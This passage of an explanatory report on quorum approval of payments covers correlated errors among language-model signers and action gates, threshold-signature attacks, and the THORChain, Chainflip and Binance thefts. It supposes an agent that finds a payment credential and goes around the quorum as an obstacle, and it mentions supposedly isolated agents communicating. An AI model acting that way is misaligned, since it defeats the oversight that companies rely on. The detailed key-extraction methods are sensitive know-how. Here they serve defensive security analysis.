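The evidence is closer to the pessimistic view. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. On another, with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even after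 Kim and colleagues allowed for shared providers and architectures. So a company that picks the best model from each vendor may be picking the ones that err most alike. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

These figures don't translate directly to signing. A signer can only approve or reject a payment, so two models that are both wrong about a bad payment have both approved it. The relevant measure is how often models err on the same payment.

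Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this kind of overlap. He gave nine models from seven vendors 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 human annotators counted as correct. For each pair of models he calculated a correlation φ between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the models always fail together. With k models and an average correlation φ̄, the effective number of independent votes is

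k / (1 + (k − 1)·φ̄)

The average correlation was 0.391, so nine models were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding more models of the same kind could not raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation.

Using models from different vendors made little difference. The average correlation was 0.389 between models from different companies and about 0.44 between models from the same one. The three most correlated pairs were all between models from different companies, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the most correlated. Human panels did better, at 4 to 6 effective votes out of ten, though Kohli's estimate treats the annotators as interchangeable. The models were also tested on sentence puzzles on which people often disagree, so the results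 may not carry over to invoices.

Yang's study is closer to the case of an agent that asks for permission. He collected 1,119 proposed agent actions, 560 of which a gate should have blocked, and submitted them to four language models and a layer of 174 fixed text-matching rules. Two of the models each missed 10.5% of the bad actions. If their errors had been independent, about 1.1% would have got past both, but 5.2% did. The rule layer alone missed 13.4%. When it was paired with a model that missed 10.5%, 1.3% got past both, almost exactly the rate expected if their errors were independent.

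Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers,

n = ln P / ln g

where P is the share that gets past the whole stack and g is the geometric mean of the individual miss rates. The two models come to about 1.3 layers, and the rule layer with one model to about 2.1. Three of the four models came from Anthropic, but a further model from a third vendor fitted the same pattern.

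The rules performed well partly because of the test material. Their developers had tuned them on one of the three collections of actions and patched them after failures on another. On the third, which covered unfamiliar subjects, the rules missed 52.9%. No one in the study tried to evade the gates. An attacker who knows the rules can word an action so that none of them matches, and Yang warns against reading a score near two as protection against such an attacker.

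Studies of software also find that models' failures are correlated, though using different models helps somewhat. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) examines programs that twelve models wrote for 224 problems. Programs by different models failed together less often than programs by the same model, which counts against the assumption in *The Six Sigma Agent*. But majority voting achieved less than half of the improvement that independent failures would give, and no group of models beat the best single model.

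Models from different vendors should mostly count as independent signers against stolen credentials, if the company also keeps the credentials apart. They should not count as independent in judgement, because the measurements suggest that two of them are worth somewhat more than one signer but well short of two. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) attributes this to overlapping training data, common base models and shared test suites, and recommends measuring the correlation again after every model update. A company may not know when an update has happened. For one of the models in Yang's study, 50 of 112 batches of answers came from a different version than the one he had requested.

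Letting any single model block an action would make better use of the models' differences than a majority vote. In the Colombian law test, a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Some of those correct answers were surely lucky guesses, though, and a company that let each of 15 models veto its payments would end up blocking most payments to its suppliers.

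### Collusion

When two officers collude, their failures are no longer independent. Two valid signatures look the same whether the officers reviewed the payment separately, agreed to split the money, or were both coerced. The signatures do record who approved the payment, which Schrock regards as a deterrent. It probably works on an employee who wants to keep her job, and less well on one who plans to flee.

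The deterrent has no obvious counterpart for AI signers. Keeping them in separate environments is also hard. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another.

Honest people can also fail together. An officer who knows that a colleague will check the same payment may look less carefully, and Schrock warns that in a larger group, nobody may feel responsible. He also recommends that, for valuable actions under an ordered policy, each approver should see the earlier approvers' decisions. This makes it harder for an attacker to tell them different stories, but it also encourages the second officer to rely on the first. To keep their decisions independent and still catch conflicting stories, each officer could record a decision before seeing her colleague's, and they could then compare the details they saw.

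### What separation buys

In the earlier calculation, 2-of-3 with a common-failure probability of 0.01 had a total risk of 0.0172. Moving to 3-of-5 reduced it to 0.0111. If the company instead keeps its three officers and cuts the common-failure probability to 0.001, the risk falls to 0.0082. With these numbers, reducing shared weaknesses lowers the risk more than moving to 3-of-5.

Choosing signers from separate organisations removes the most shared dependencies at once, because organisations usually have their own administrators, networks and managers. This would have helped at Ronin, as long as no organisation could sign for another. But it slows approval, and organisations that buy the same signing service still share a supplier.

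Separate devices protect against a lost phone or malware on one laptop, but an administrator who manages every device can undo that protection. If the officers also use different signing software, a malicious update to one program affects only the officers who use it. The company must then maintain two programs and make sure both produce the same action hash for the same payment. Using different software adds little protection if both programs get their data from the same source, as the KelpDAO theft suggests, or if both officers look at the same falsified web page.

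Separate enrolment authorities take relatively little effort to set up, and they cover a weakness that the other measures leave open. If the finance department and the company's bank each enrol one of the two required signers, neither can fill the quorum with invented signers. The verifier must require one signature from each list, because if the lists were merged, either authority could supply both signers.

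If a company wants software among its signers, Yang's results favour one language model and one set of fixed rules over two language models. The rules should check facts that don't depend on an attacker's wording, such as whether the recipient's account is on file.

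## Attacks on joint signature schemes

Forgery is harder to rule out for a joint signature than for a single one, because the attacker may be one of the signers. In a 2-of-3 scheme, a dishonest officer helps to create the key and takes part in signing, and the scheme must keep her from using that access to sign without a second officer. Several published schemes failed to prevent this. In 2026, attackers also robbed two networks that had split their keys among many machines, THORChain and Chainflip, and each attacker ended up able to sign alone.

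### What a single share reveals

Shamir's secret sharing hides the key s on the line f(x) = s + a·x. For example, if s = 42, a = 17 and arithmetic is modulo 101, the officers' shares f(1), f(2) and f(3) are 59, 76 and 93. Officers 1 and 2 recover the key as 2·59 − 76 = 42. Officer 1 alone knows only that s + a = 59, and each possible key fits that equation with exactly one slope a (key 0 with slope 59, key 1 with slope 58, and so on). Because a is random, all 101 keys remain equally likely, and no amount of computing power would help her narrow them down. Likewise, when the quorum is m, any m − 1 shares reveal nothing about the key.

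This guarantee doesn't cover the machine that chose the line. If one machine picks s and hands out the shares, whoever controls it has the whole key. In distributed key generation, each officer instead picks a random line of her own, gives every officer one value from it, and adds up the values she holds. The totals lie on a new line, and nobody knows the key, which is where that line crosses the axis. The FROST specification by Connolly and colleagues leaves key generation to the implementer and describes only a version with a dealer, in an appendix. A wallet can therefore follow the specification even though one machine once knew the key.

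Schnorr signatures, which FROST produces, use a fixed public point G on an elliptic curve. Multiplying G by a number is easy, but nobody knows a feasible way for today's computers to get from s·G back to s, so S = s·G can serve as the public key. To sign, the holder of s picks a fresh random number r, publishes R = r·G, and computes the response z = r + c·s, where the challenge c is a hash of R, S and the message. The verifier checks that

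z·G = R + c·S

The response is a sum, so several signers can each supply a part of it. Attackers can exploit the same property.

### Rogue keys

The simplest way for two officers to sign jointly is to add their public keys. If the keys are A = a·G and B = b·G, the joint key is A + B, and the sum of the officers' responses is a valid signature under it.

Now suppose that the attacker is the second officer and waits until he has seen A. He picks a number b and, instead of b·G, publishes

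B = b·G − A

Suppose an honest officer has the public key A = a·G, and a dishonest officer announces B = b·G − A as his own. The joint key becomes A + (b·G − A) = b·G. The dishonest officer knows b, so he can sign for both of them without the honest officer's knowledge. He doesn't know B's private key, b − a, but he doesn't need it to sign.

Requiring a proof of possession stops the attacker. Everyone who enrols a public key must also sign a message with the matching private key, which the attacker can't do for B without knowing a. Later copying the public keys into a new system without checking the proofs removes this protection.

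MuSig, which Maxwell, Poelstra and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Simple Schnorr Multi-Signatures with Applications to Bitcoin*, needs no such proof. It multiplies each key by a coefficient before adding:

X = h₁·A + h₂·B

Each coefficient is a hash of the full list of keys together with the key it multiplies. To cancel A, the attacker would have to publish B = (b·G − h₁·A)/h₂. But the coefficients h₁ and h₂ depend on B, so he cannot compute them until he has chosen B, and every change to B changes them both.

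A rogue-key attack doesn't work against a verifier that counts separate signatures, because the verifier never adds keys together. The attacker could get a rogue key onto the list but couldn't sign with it. Distributed key generation is vulnerable, because the last participant could choose a contribution that cancels everyone else's. The original FROST design therefore requires each participant to prove that they know the secret behind their own contribution.

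### Many signing sessions at once

Early schemes with two rounds had a less obvious weakness. Each signer sends her R in the first round and her response in the second. A dishonest co-signer can wait for the honest officer's R before choosing his own, which gives him some influence over the challenge c. This doesn't help him in a single session, but *On the Security of Two-Round Multi-Signatures* (Drijvers et al., 2019) showed that it does if he can keep many sessions open and combine the officer's responses. The attack uses Wagner's algorithm, which searches k lists for numbers that add up to a target. For 256-bit keys it takes roughly k·2^(256/(1 + log₂ k)) steps. With 127 open sessions, k is 128 and the attack takes about 2³⁹ steps, which is practical.

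Benhamouda, Lepoint and colleagues (2020), in *On the (in)security of ROS*, made the attack almost free for anyone who can open 256 sessions. (ROS is the name of the underlying problem about systems of linear equations.) The honest officer's device has sent R₁ to R₂₅₆ and is waiting. For each session j the attacker prepares two possible challenges, cⱼ and cⱼ′, by trying two different random contributions of his own. He then computes the weights

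wⱼ = 2^(j−1) / (cⱼ′ − cⱼ)

and the weighted sum R* of all the Rⱼ. From R* and the payment that he wants to forge, he computes the challenge c* that a signature on this payment would need.

With these weights, switching session j from cⱼ to cⱼ′ adds exactly 2^(j−1) to the weighted sum of the challenges. The 256 switches therefore work like the binary digits of a number, and he can set them so that the weighted sum equals c*. The device answers each session with zⱼ = rⱼ + (chosen challenge)·a, and the attacker adds up the answers:

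Σ wⱼ·zⱼ = Σ wⱼ·rⱼ + c*·a

This is the officer's response for the forged payment. The attacker adds his own part, c*·b, to get a valid joint signature. The device has signed only 256 other messages, all of which may have been harmless.

The paper lists an early version of FROST and the two-round version of MuSig among the broken schemes. A person approving requests on a phone is unlikely to have 256 approvals open at the same time, but an automated signing service might, particularly if an AI agent can send it unlimited small requests.

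FROST now prevents the attack with a binding factor. Each device commits to two random numbers, dᵢ and eᵢ, and signs with

rᵢ = dᵢ + βᵢ·eᵢ

where βᵢ is a hash that covers the signer's number, the message and everyone's commitments. If the attacker changes his contribution to a session, βᵢ changes, and so does the honest officer's R for that session. R* then depends on how he sets the switches, but he needs R* to work out how to set them. MuSig's designers had returned to three rounds, in which the signers first exchange hashes of their R values so that nobody can choose last. This costs one more message per signature.

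The device must never reuse the pair (dᵢ, eᵢ). Each response is a linear equation with three unknowns, dᵢ, eᵢ and the key share, so three responses from the same pair are generally enough to calculate the share. A signing server restored from a backup could reuse a pair without any attacker involved.

### How many honest signers must take part

A security proof for a threshold scheme shows that nobody can produce a forgery, but authors have defined "forgery" differently. *Better than Advertised Security for Non-interactive Threshold Signatures* (Bellare, Crites and colleagues, 2022) ranks the definitions by strength. Under the weakest, a signature on a payment is not a forgery if at least one honest signer contributed to it. A stronger definition requires the number of honest contributors to be at least m minus the number of corrupted signers.

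| Signing policy | Corrupted signers | Honest signers needed, weakest definition | Honest signers needed, stronger definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-of-3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2-of-3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 3-of-5 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 100-of-150 | 10 | 1 | 90 |

The definitions are equivalent for a 2-of-3 scheme with one dishonest officer, but they differ widely for a 100-of-150 scheme. There, a proof under the weakest definition would still hold even if ten corrupted signers could turn a single honest contribution into a complete signature, and the authority cut would then be a poor measure of the real risk. A buyer who reads that a scheme is "provably secure" should ask which definition the proof uses.

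Bellare and colleagues proved that the threshold version of BLS, another common signature scheme, meets the stronger definition. FROST meets an even stricter definition, which also requires the honest contributions to belong to the same signing request. Even under the strictest definition, a signature on a false payment request does not count as a forgery if enough honest signers were tricked into signing it.

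### Checks missing from wallet software

Ethereum accounts and most Bitcoin addresses use ECDSA instead of Schnorr. The ECDSA formula multiplies secret numbers together, so signers can't simply add their parts. Gennaro and Goldfeder's widely used protocols, GG18 and GG20, solve this with Paillier encryption, which lets people calculate with numbers they can't read. One signer encrypts her secret number a under her own Paillier key and sends it to a colleague. He multiplies the encrypted number by his secret b, adds a random mask β and returns the result. She decrypts a·b + β, which should tell her nothing about b.

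All of this happens modulo a large number N, which is part of her Paillier key and should be the product of two large primes. A dishonest signer can build N from many small primes instead. If p is one of them and she sends an encryption of a = N/p, the product depends only on the remainder of b after division by p:

a·b ≡ (N/p)·(b mod p) (mod N)

If β is smaller than N/p, she divides the decrypted number by N/p and rounds down to get the secret's remainder modulo p. The remainders for sixteen different 17-bit primes are enough to determine a 256-bit secret.

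The custody company Fireblocks disclosed this weakness in August 2023 as one of a set of flaws it named BitForge. The affected wallets did not require a proof that N was free of small factors. An attacker needed control of one signer and, in the most exposed implementations, only 16 signatures. Requiring the proof fixed the flaw. BitForge also covered the two-party protocol Lindell17, whose design assumes that the parties stop after a failed signature. Some wallets let them continue, and each failed attempt could reveal one bit of the key, so 256 attempts could reveal all of it.

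In the same month, the security firm Verichains presented TSSHOCK, a group of attacks on another proof in GG18 and GG20. Each signer gives this proof about values she publishes during setup. Some programs repeated the proof too few times, and others combined its inputs ambiguously before hashing them, so a dishonest signer could fake it and then recover the whole key. The fixes were to restore the full number of repetitions and encode the inputs unambiguously.

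These flaws matter for agent wallets because some of these wallets make the agent a signer. In the 2-of-3 wallet that *Guardian* proposes, the agent holds a key share. If such a wallet ran software with the BitForge flaw, an attacker who had taken over the agent could act as a signer in the protocol and extract the other shares. The authority cut would then fall from two to one.

### One malicious signer at THORChain

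THORChain lets people exchange coins between blockchains and keeps deposits in vaults whose keys are split among validators with GG20. On 15 May 2026, one validator emptied a vault. THORChain puts the loss at about $10 million, while *One bad node* (Peterson, 2026) puts it at roughly $10.7 million across at least nine blockchains.

Anyone can become a THORChain validator by depositing several hundred thousand dollars' worth of coins. The attacker did so, and published a Paillier key with many small factors when the validators set up the vault. The software checked only for a few tiny factors, so it accepted the key. He then joined in signing and made it fail 864 times in two and a half days. Each failure revealed a little more of the other validators' key shares, until he could compute the vault's key and move everything at once.

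The malformed key alone would not have been enough. THORChain estimates that in its version of the software, the attack known since 2023 had about a 1 in 131,000 chance of revealing anything in a given session. Two further flaws meant the attacker didn't have to rely on chance. The software checked the two halves of one proof separately but didn't check that they belonged together, so the attacker could pass it with a number of his choice. Another proof hid a sensitive value behind a random number from far too small a range.

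All three flaws were in a code library that THORChain had taken from Binance. Binance fixed two of them in August 2023 and the third in 2024, but THORChain still ran an older copy. Its team had reviewed the weaknesses one at a time and judged each to be minor, and in late 2025 it concluded that BitForge and TSSHOCK did not apply to its version. THORChain calls the attack a zero-day because nobody had published the combination, which may be true, but installing the published fixes would have stopped it. The team waited because changing cryptographic code takes a lot of work, and it preferred to spend that effort on replacing GG20. In November 2025, THORChain hired a company to adapt the successor, DKLS, to identify any participant who makes signing fail.

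No alarm went off during the 864 failures because validators often drop out for innocent reasons, and THORChain did not track failures by validator. It now plans to do so and is also considering vaults that need two signatures from different schemes, so that a flaw in one scheme would not be enough to compromise a vault.

According to Yellow's *Ledger CTO Flags MPC Risk After THORChain's $10.8M Vault Hit*, Guillemet, the technology chief of the hardware wallet maker Ledger, warned that AI tools for finding vulnerabilities may be making such attacks easier. THORChain's experience suggests that the tools still needed expert help. Its team already had the compromised key shares and used the most advanced AI models available to try to reproduce the attack, but two cryptographers had to work around the clock alongside the models to get a working version.

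### The Chainflip theft

Chainflip, another exchange between blockchains, had a much higher threshold. The Block's *Chainflip's FLIP drops 34% after attacker drains $4.86 million from vault* (2026) reports that 150 validators shared the signing key, that 100 had to take part in each signature, and that the key changed every three days. On 21 November 2026 an attacker nevertheless used valid signatures that the network had never requested to take about 12.6 million dollars, nearly everything in Chainflip's Bitcoin and Ethereum vaults.

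Chainflip's *Incident Report* (2026), published two days later, gives a cause but cautions that the investigation is continuing and some steps are unconfirmed. The attacker registered as a validator with the minimum deposit. He never joined the group that signs, but the existing validators accepted network connections from any registered candidate. He apparently used such a connection to exploit a memory flaw in a networking library that the validator software used. This let him run his own code on the validators' machines and copy the key shares stored there. Once he had enough shares, he could sign on his own computer.

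If this account is right, the attacker met the threshold by stealing shares from many machines, without breaking the signature scheme itself. Chainflip does not say how many machines, but a key that needs 100 shares should have required at least 100. Breaking into that many separately secured machines would take an enormous amount of work. When they all run the same flawed library and accept connections from strangers, a program can repeat mostly the same attack on each one. This is the common failure from the earlier calculation, where adding signers hardly reduced the risk.

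Changing the key every three days makes stolen shares useless if the thief needs longer than that to collect enough of them, but the attacker took less than 20 hours from registration to the first theft. Changing the key afterwards did not fully protect the Bitcoin vault either, because coins at an old Bitcoin address stay under the old key until someone moves them. The new keys were active by 08:22 UTC, but according to Onchain Diary's *Chainflip*, the attacker took a further 10.48 bitcoin at 11:24 with the stolen key.

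Chainflip had one chance to limit the damage, when a monitor reported the Bitcoin theft at 06:49, eight minutes after it began and 22 minutes before the attacker emptied the Ethereum vault. Chainflip was still testing the monitor, which had raised false alarms, so nobody had connected it to the system that alerts staff. The attacker's Ethereum transaction also had an unusual nonce, a number that Chainflip increases by one with each withdrawal. The nonce had reached about 315,000, but the attacker's had 39 digits. A stricter check on the nonce would probably not have stopped the attacker, who could have used the next number, but an unexpected nonce would be a good trigger for an automatic pause.

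Keeping keys in hardware that never releases them would have made them much harder to copy. Hardware security modules, which banks use to protect keys, do this for ordinary signing keys but help less with threshold schemes. *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* (Porechna, 2026) points out that each signer's part in a threshold signature is a special calculation that standard modules don't support.

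### Standards and quantum computers

NIST has no standard for threshold signing yet. It is collecting schemes for public evaluation under a call whose second draft appeared in March 2025. The FROST specification comes from a research group associated with the IETF and has informational status, so it is not an internet standard. FROST signatures have the same form as ordinary Schnorr-type signatures, including Ed25519, which NIST has approved, so a company can use FROST with a standard verifier. However, no standards body has endorsed the way the officers produce the signature.

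A large quantum computer would break every scheme described so far, because it could calculate the private key s from the public key s·G. This would be especially bad for a threshold scheme, because the group has a single public key and anyone who found the matching private key could sign without any of the officers. A US executive order of June 2026 requires the most important federal systems to switch to quantum-resistant signatures by the end of 2031.

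NIST has already standardized quantum-resistant signatures for single signers. ML-DSA relies on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and SLH-DSA relies only on hash functions. Porechna describes threshold versions of lattice signatures as under active research and standardization but not yet in everyday use, as threshold ECDSA is. Threshold versions of hash-based signatures are harder to build. Signers can combine Schnorr responses by adding them, but the hash of a sum has no useful relation to the hashes of its parts. The signers would have to compute the hash function jointly, on inputs that none of them may see, and Porechna cites a 2026 result by Kondi, Kumar and Vanegas that rules out the alternatives that need less computation.

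### Separating the quorum from the signature

Porechna proposes replacing the split signature with individual ones. Each officer signs with her own ordinary key, under any secure algorithm, and the officers also produce a joint "seal" for the payment. The verifier requires both the individual signatures and the seal.

The seal relies on Shamir sharing. The officers prepare a supply of one-time slots in advance. For each slot they jointly generate two secret numbers, k₁ and k₂, which none of them knows, and each officer i keeps a share of both. The verifier stores a hash of each officer's shares, mixed with random data so that nobody can guess them. When a payment comes up, everyone computes a number x from a hash of the payment, the signing policy and the slot. Officer i calculates

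σᵢ = k₁ᵢ·x + k₂ᵢ

and signs a message that contains σᵢ and reveals her shares for this slot. The verifier checks the signatures, compares the revealed shares with the stored hashes, and repeats the calculation. From m correct values it obtains the seal σ = k₁·x + k₂ and marks the slot as used.

The main gain is that the signature algorithm can be replaced. To move to SLH-DSA, each officer registers a new key, and nothing else changes. Officers can switch at different times, although an approval is only as strong as the weakest algorithm in it. With a threshold signature, a new algorithm requires a new way of generating keys, a new signing protocol and a new security proof. The signing keys can also stay in standard hardware modules when officers sign separately.

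The design also makes stolen signing keys less useful. Under an ordinary 2-of-3 multisignature, a thief with two officers' keys can approve anything. With this design, the thief also needs their shares for an unused slot. The officers can renew those shares regularly, which makes old copies useless. But if an officer keeps her signing key and her shares on the same computer, anyone who takes over that computer gets both, as at Chainflip.

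This protection can fail when two officers approve a payment that never goes through. They have revealed their shares for a slot that the verifier still treats as unused, so a thief with their signing keys can attach those shares to a payment of his own. Porechna recommends freezing such slots as soon as anyone discovers that a key has been stolen.

For a plain quorum, the joint calculation seems to add little. Once m officers have revealed shares that match the stored hashes, those shares determine the seal, and the verifier has no independent value to compare it with. Giving each officer a random one-time password, stored as a hash, would probably do much the same. The shared secrets could matter more for the richer policies that Porechna sketches but doesn't cover in her security analysis, such as a spending limit that the system enforces without showing anyone the running total.

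The verifier has to run special code, so the design can't protect an ordinary Bitcoin account directly. A hardware module could check the approvals and then sign with a master key, but it would become a single point of failure. Preparing 10,000 slots for 20 officers requires each officer to send only about 12 megabytes. The only implementation so far is a demonstration program from EternaX Labs, where Porechna works, and it uses classical cryptography in place of the quantum-resistant algorithms.

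A company that pays suppliers through its own verifier would naturally compare Porechna's design with a multisignature, which is simpler and needs no slots. Like Porechna's design, a multisignature lets officers replace their keys one by one and keep them in standard hardware. The main advantage of Porechna's design is that a thief must steal a second secret.

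## Ways around the quorum

An attacker who can move the company's money without going through the verifier needs no signatures, and so doesn't need the officers' signing keys. The third premise of the security argument is that every way of moving the money passes through the verifier, a property computer scientists call complete mediation. Testing the verifier can't establish this. In the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, for instance, the gate stopped every false approval partly because the models had no other way to reach the tool. To find out whether a real company has complete mediation, someone has to list all the ways money can leave its account, including those nobody currently uses for payments.

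### Paths to the bank account

On the intended path, the purchasing agent calls a payment tool, the tool passes the request to the verifier, and the verifier releases the payment once two officers have signed. At least four other paths may lead to the same account.

The agent's server may store a bank password so that the agent can read the account balance. If the password also permits payments, an agent that finds it can pay the supplier without the quorum's approval. This can happen without an attacker if the agent treats the quorum as an obstacle to finishing its job.

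Some banks accept payment orders that carry the company's own digital signature. The company might run a signing service, software that receives requests and uses a key to sign them, and set it to sign only after the officers approve. Blockdaemon's *Mind The Gap* (2024) explains that such a system records the approvals but the final signature doesn't depend on them, so whoever controls the service can sign a payment that nobody approved. The records may reveal this, but only after the money has gone.

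The last two paths are recovery and administration. The bank may replace a lost credential after a phone call from the finance director, and an administrator may be able to edit the signing policy or install a new version of the verifier.

| Path | What an attacker needs | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Guarded tool | Two officers' signatures | The quorum |
| Direct credential | A password or access key that permits payments | Give the agent read-only access and let only the verifier hold payment credentials |
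| Signing service | A way to send it requests | Make the service check the officers' signatures itself |
| Recovery | A recovery key or a persuasive phone call | Several signers, a delay, and a notice to every officer |
| Changes to policy or software | An administrator's account | At least as many signers as the largest payment requires |

### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, through its signing service. TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency, calls it the largest crypto theft on record in *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance in the Largest Hack* (2026). Binance published its initial findings on 3 November, and Help Net Security's *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* describes them in detail.

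The attack began in June with an engineer on the team that deploys and runs Binance's wallet software. He was looking for an AI coding tool and installed a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program that installs other software on Macs. Binance's security team noticed, replaced his computer and reset his credentials. By then the attackers had learned his role and the names of his colleagues.

In September, someone posing as a project director contacted a different engineer through a genuine job platform. After two interviews with a company that did not exist, the engineer downloaded a coding test onto his work computer. The test contained malware that Binance's protection software missed. Binance called it "0-day malware", which suggests an attack nobody could have known about. Will Dormann, a vulnerability analyst, objected that the attackers had simply persuaded two employees to download and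 run malware.

On 20 October the attackers used this computer and an internal Binance AI tool to take over two more engineers' machines, one belonging to the engineer they had targeted in June and the other to an engineer who worked on wallet software. Mynavi News' *Binance、約1兆円規模の暗号資産被害の手口を公表* (2026) notes that Binance has not explained which function of the AI tool they abused. The theft is therefore not evidence that an AI agent misbehaved or followed hidden instructions. On the computer of the engineer targeted in June, the attackers found a token that let its holder deploy containers, which are packaged programs that run on a company's servers.

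Nine days later the attackers logged in to the wallet engineer's computer with credentials stolen from his colleague, deployed a container and ran a malicious script. According to Binance's preliminary findings, they gained access to the internal service that signs transactions for its hot wallets, which stay online so that customers can withdraw quickly.

The transfers began at 20:05 UTC, according to Crypto Valley Journal (2026). Within four minutes, five wallets had sent 233 million XRP, worth about $296 million. Transfers on the Solana and Optimism blockchains followed, and at 20:20 another wallet sent 18,270 bitcoin, worth about $1.47 billion.

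On Ethereum, the attackers submitted 50 signed delegations from a wallet known as Binance 14, each of which could let the attackers' program act for the wallet. Each delegation was valid for only one value of the wallet's transaction counter. The wallet was so busy that its counter kept advancing, so the attackers covered 50 successive values, and one of them matched. At 20:24 their program moved 167,464 ether and 63 other kinds of token, together worth about $2.5 billion, in a single transaction. Binance 14 also had authority over a separate Binance account, from which the attackers took another 823 million USDC.

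Most of the money was gone within about 20 minutes. Tether and Circle, which issue dollar-pegged coins, can freeze them at a given address and began to do so about an hour after the first transfers. By then the attackers had exchanged some $786 million of these coins for others that no issuer can freeze. Binance says that it and its partners froze or intercepted about $2.85 billion in total (The Block, 2026). TRM Labs counts about $2.7 billion frozen. It also counts a further $2.4 billion in ether and bitcoin that the attackers still held, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *North Korea behind $6.3 billion Binance crypto theft*. The FBI attributes the theft to North Korean hackers, an accusation that Kim Jong-un's sister called a "grave political provocation".

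### Statements and inferences

Binance's account changed as its investigation progressed. About six hours after the first transfers, Binance's *Security Incident Update* suggested that one engineer's laptop might have let an attacker reach a service container and submit withdrawals. It reported no evidence that any private key had leaked. Later that day the company announced more points of entry, and in its findings of 3 November it named the signing service. Those findings are still preliminary, and Binance says independent reviewers will examine them.

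TRM Labs had already inferred the role of the signing service from public blockchain data. A phishing attack that tricked Binance into signing the delegations could have explained those alone, but the attackers had also received funds from wallets on nine other blockchains through ordinary signed transfers. Live Trading News' *Binance* (2026) quotes TRM's observation that wallets with different types of keys "produced valid signatures for the attacker within about half an hour". Stealing so many different keys at once would be harder than taking over the one system that uses them all.

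A second Ethereum wallet, Binance 16, has its own key and sent $174 million directly to the attackers without any delegation. Protos' *How the Binance hack happened on-chain on Ethereum* therefore describes the delegation as mainly a convenience for attackers who could already obtain signatures. Binance's findings later matched TRM's inference, so the role of the signing service seems fairly well established.

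How the attackers obtained the 50 delegations is less certain. TRM reads them as a sign that the attackers had only temporary access or had to submit requests through a system. Finance.ua's *Binance опублікувала попередній звіт щодо пограбування*, which summarizes Binance's findings, mentions 50 signing transactions, whereas TRM found one Ethereum transaction that carried 50 delegations. Both can be right if the attackers asked the signing service for 50 signatures and then submitted them together.

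Binance estimates the loss at $6.34 billion, TRM at $6.36 billion across ten blockchains, and Elliptic, another tracing company, at $6.43 billion across eleven.

### One source of requests

Binance had split its wallet keys among several parties. According to Mynavi News, it used multiparty computation, the family of methods that includes threshold signing. If no shares leaked, the share holders must have produced the signatures, and any checks they ran first did not stop them. This would be expected if the share holders are programs that sign whatever the signing service sends them.

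Donnelly (2026) points out in *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* that exchanges pay customers from hot wallets without human involvement. One such wallet, Binance 14, has sent 18.9 million transactions, far too many for people to review.

Splitting a key protects against a thief who copies one share, but if all the share holders trust the same source of requests, that source alone determines what gets signed. Blockdaemon, which sells key management, recommends threshold signatures to close the gap between approval and signing. This can work if each officer keeps a share on her own device and checks the payment before signing. If the three shares are instead on three servers that sign whatever one signing service sends them, an attacker only has to compromise that service.

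At Binance, the split key also slowed the response. The company suspended withdrawals, but the delegation was recorded on Ethereum and worked independently of Binance's systems. The attackers used it to collect new deposits at 20:41, 21:04 and 22:39, and a last transfer went through at 23:56. To cancel the delegation, Binance needed another signature from Binance 14, but nobody held a complete key to sign with immediately. Its staff had to devise a special procedure, which they completed at 00:10, almost four hours after the attackers had submitted the delegations.

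The attackers had obtained 50 signatures from the same wallet with no such difficulty, presumably because the signing service collected the shares' contributions for them. According to Crypto Valley Journal, TRM advises exchanges to prepare, approve and test a cancellation procedure in advance. The policy could let a single signer trigger this procedure, because cancelling a delegation doesn't move money.

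### Share holders that check for themselves

Suppose the finance company splits its payment key among three servers, any two of which can sign. Each server receives the full payment request and the officers' signatures, computes the action hash itself, and checks the signatures against its own copy of the policy. An attacker who controls the signing service can now delay or block payments, but can't forge one without compromising two officers or two of the servers.

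The servers also need separate administrators and separate ways to install software. If one token can deploy a new program on all three, whoever steals it can remove all three checks.

An exchange can't ask officers to sign every withdrawal, but each holder of a key share could look up the customer's request and refuse to sign if there is none. This would probably have stopped most of the Binance transfers, unless the attackers could also have falsified the customer records. TRM recommends a simpler rule that would have dealt with the delegation, which is to reject any delegation the exchange doesn't expect. It also recommends treating a request for many delegations at successive counter values as a sign of a break-in, and using separate signing systems for different blockchains and types of wallet, so that an attacker who gets into one system can't empty every wallet.

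Spending limits are harder for the servers to enforce separately, because each has a record only of the payments it helped to sign. Suppose each of three servers stops after signing for 100,000 euros in a day. An attacker who can get payments approved arranges three of 50,000 euros and has a different pair of servers sign each one. Every server has then signed for 100,000 euros, but 150,000 euros have left the account.

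The worst case for an m-of-n policy with f corrupted servers, where f is less than m, follows from counting the honest ones. Each payment needs at least m − f of them, and together the n − f honest servers will sign for at most (n − f)·L. The total that can leave in a day is therefore at most

(n − f)·L / (m − f)

With a 2-of-3 quorum, the total can reach 150,000 euros a day if all the servers are honest and 200,000 if one is corrupted. To keep the total within 100,000 euros despite one corrupted server, each server's limit would have to be 50,000. The company could then pay out at most 75,000 euros a day when all three servers are honest. A shared record of payments would avoid this reduction, but an attacker who could alter the record could bypass the limit.

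### Errors in the verifier

Even if every payment passes through the verifier, a programming mistake can make the quorum worthless. Three such mistakes are easy to make and to test for.

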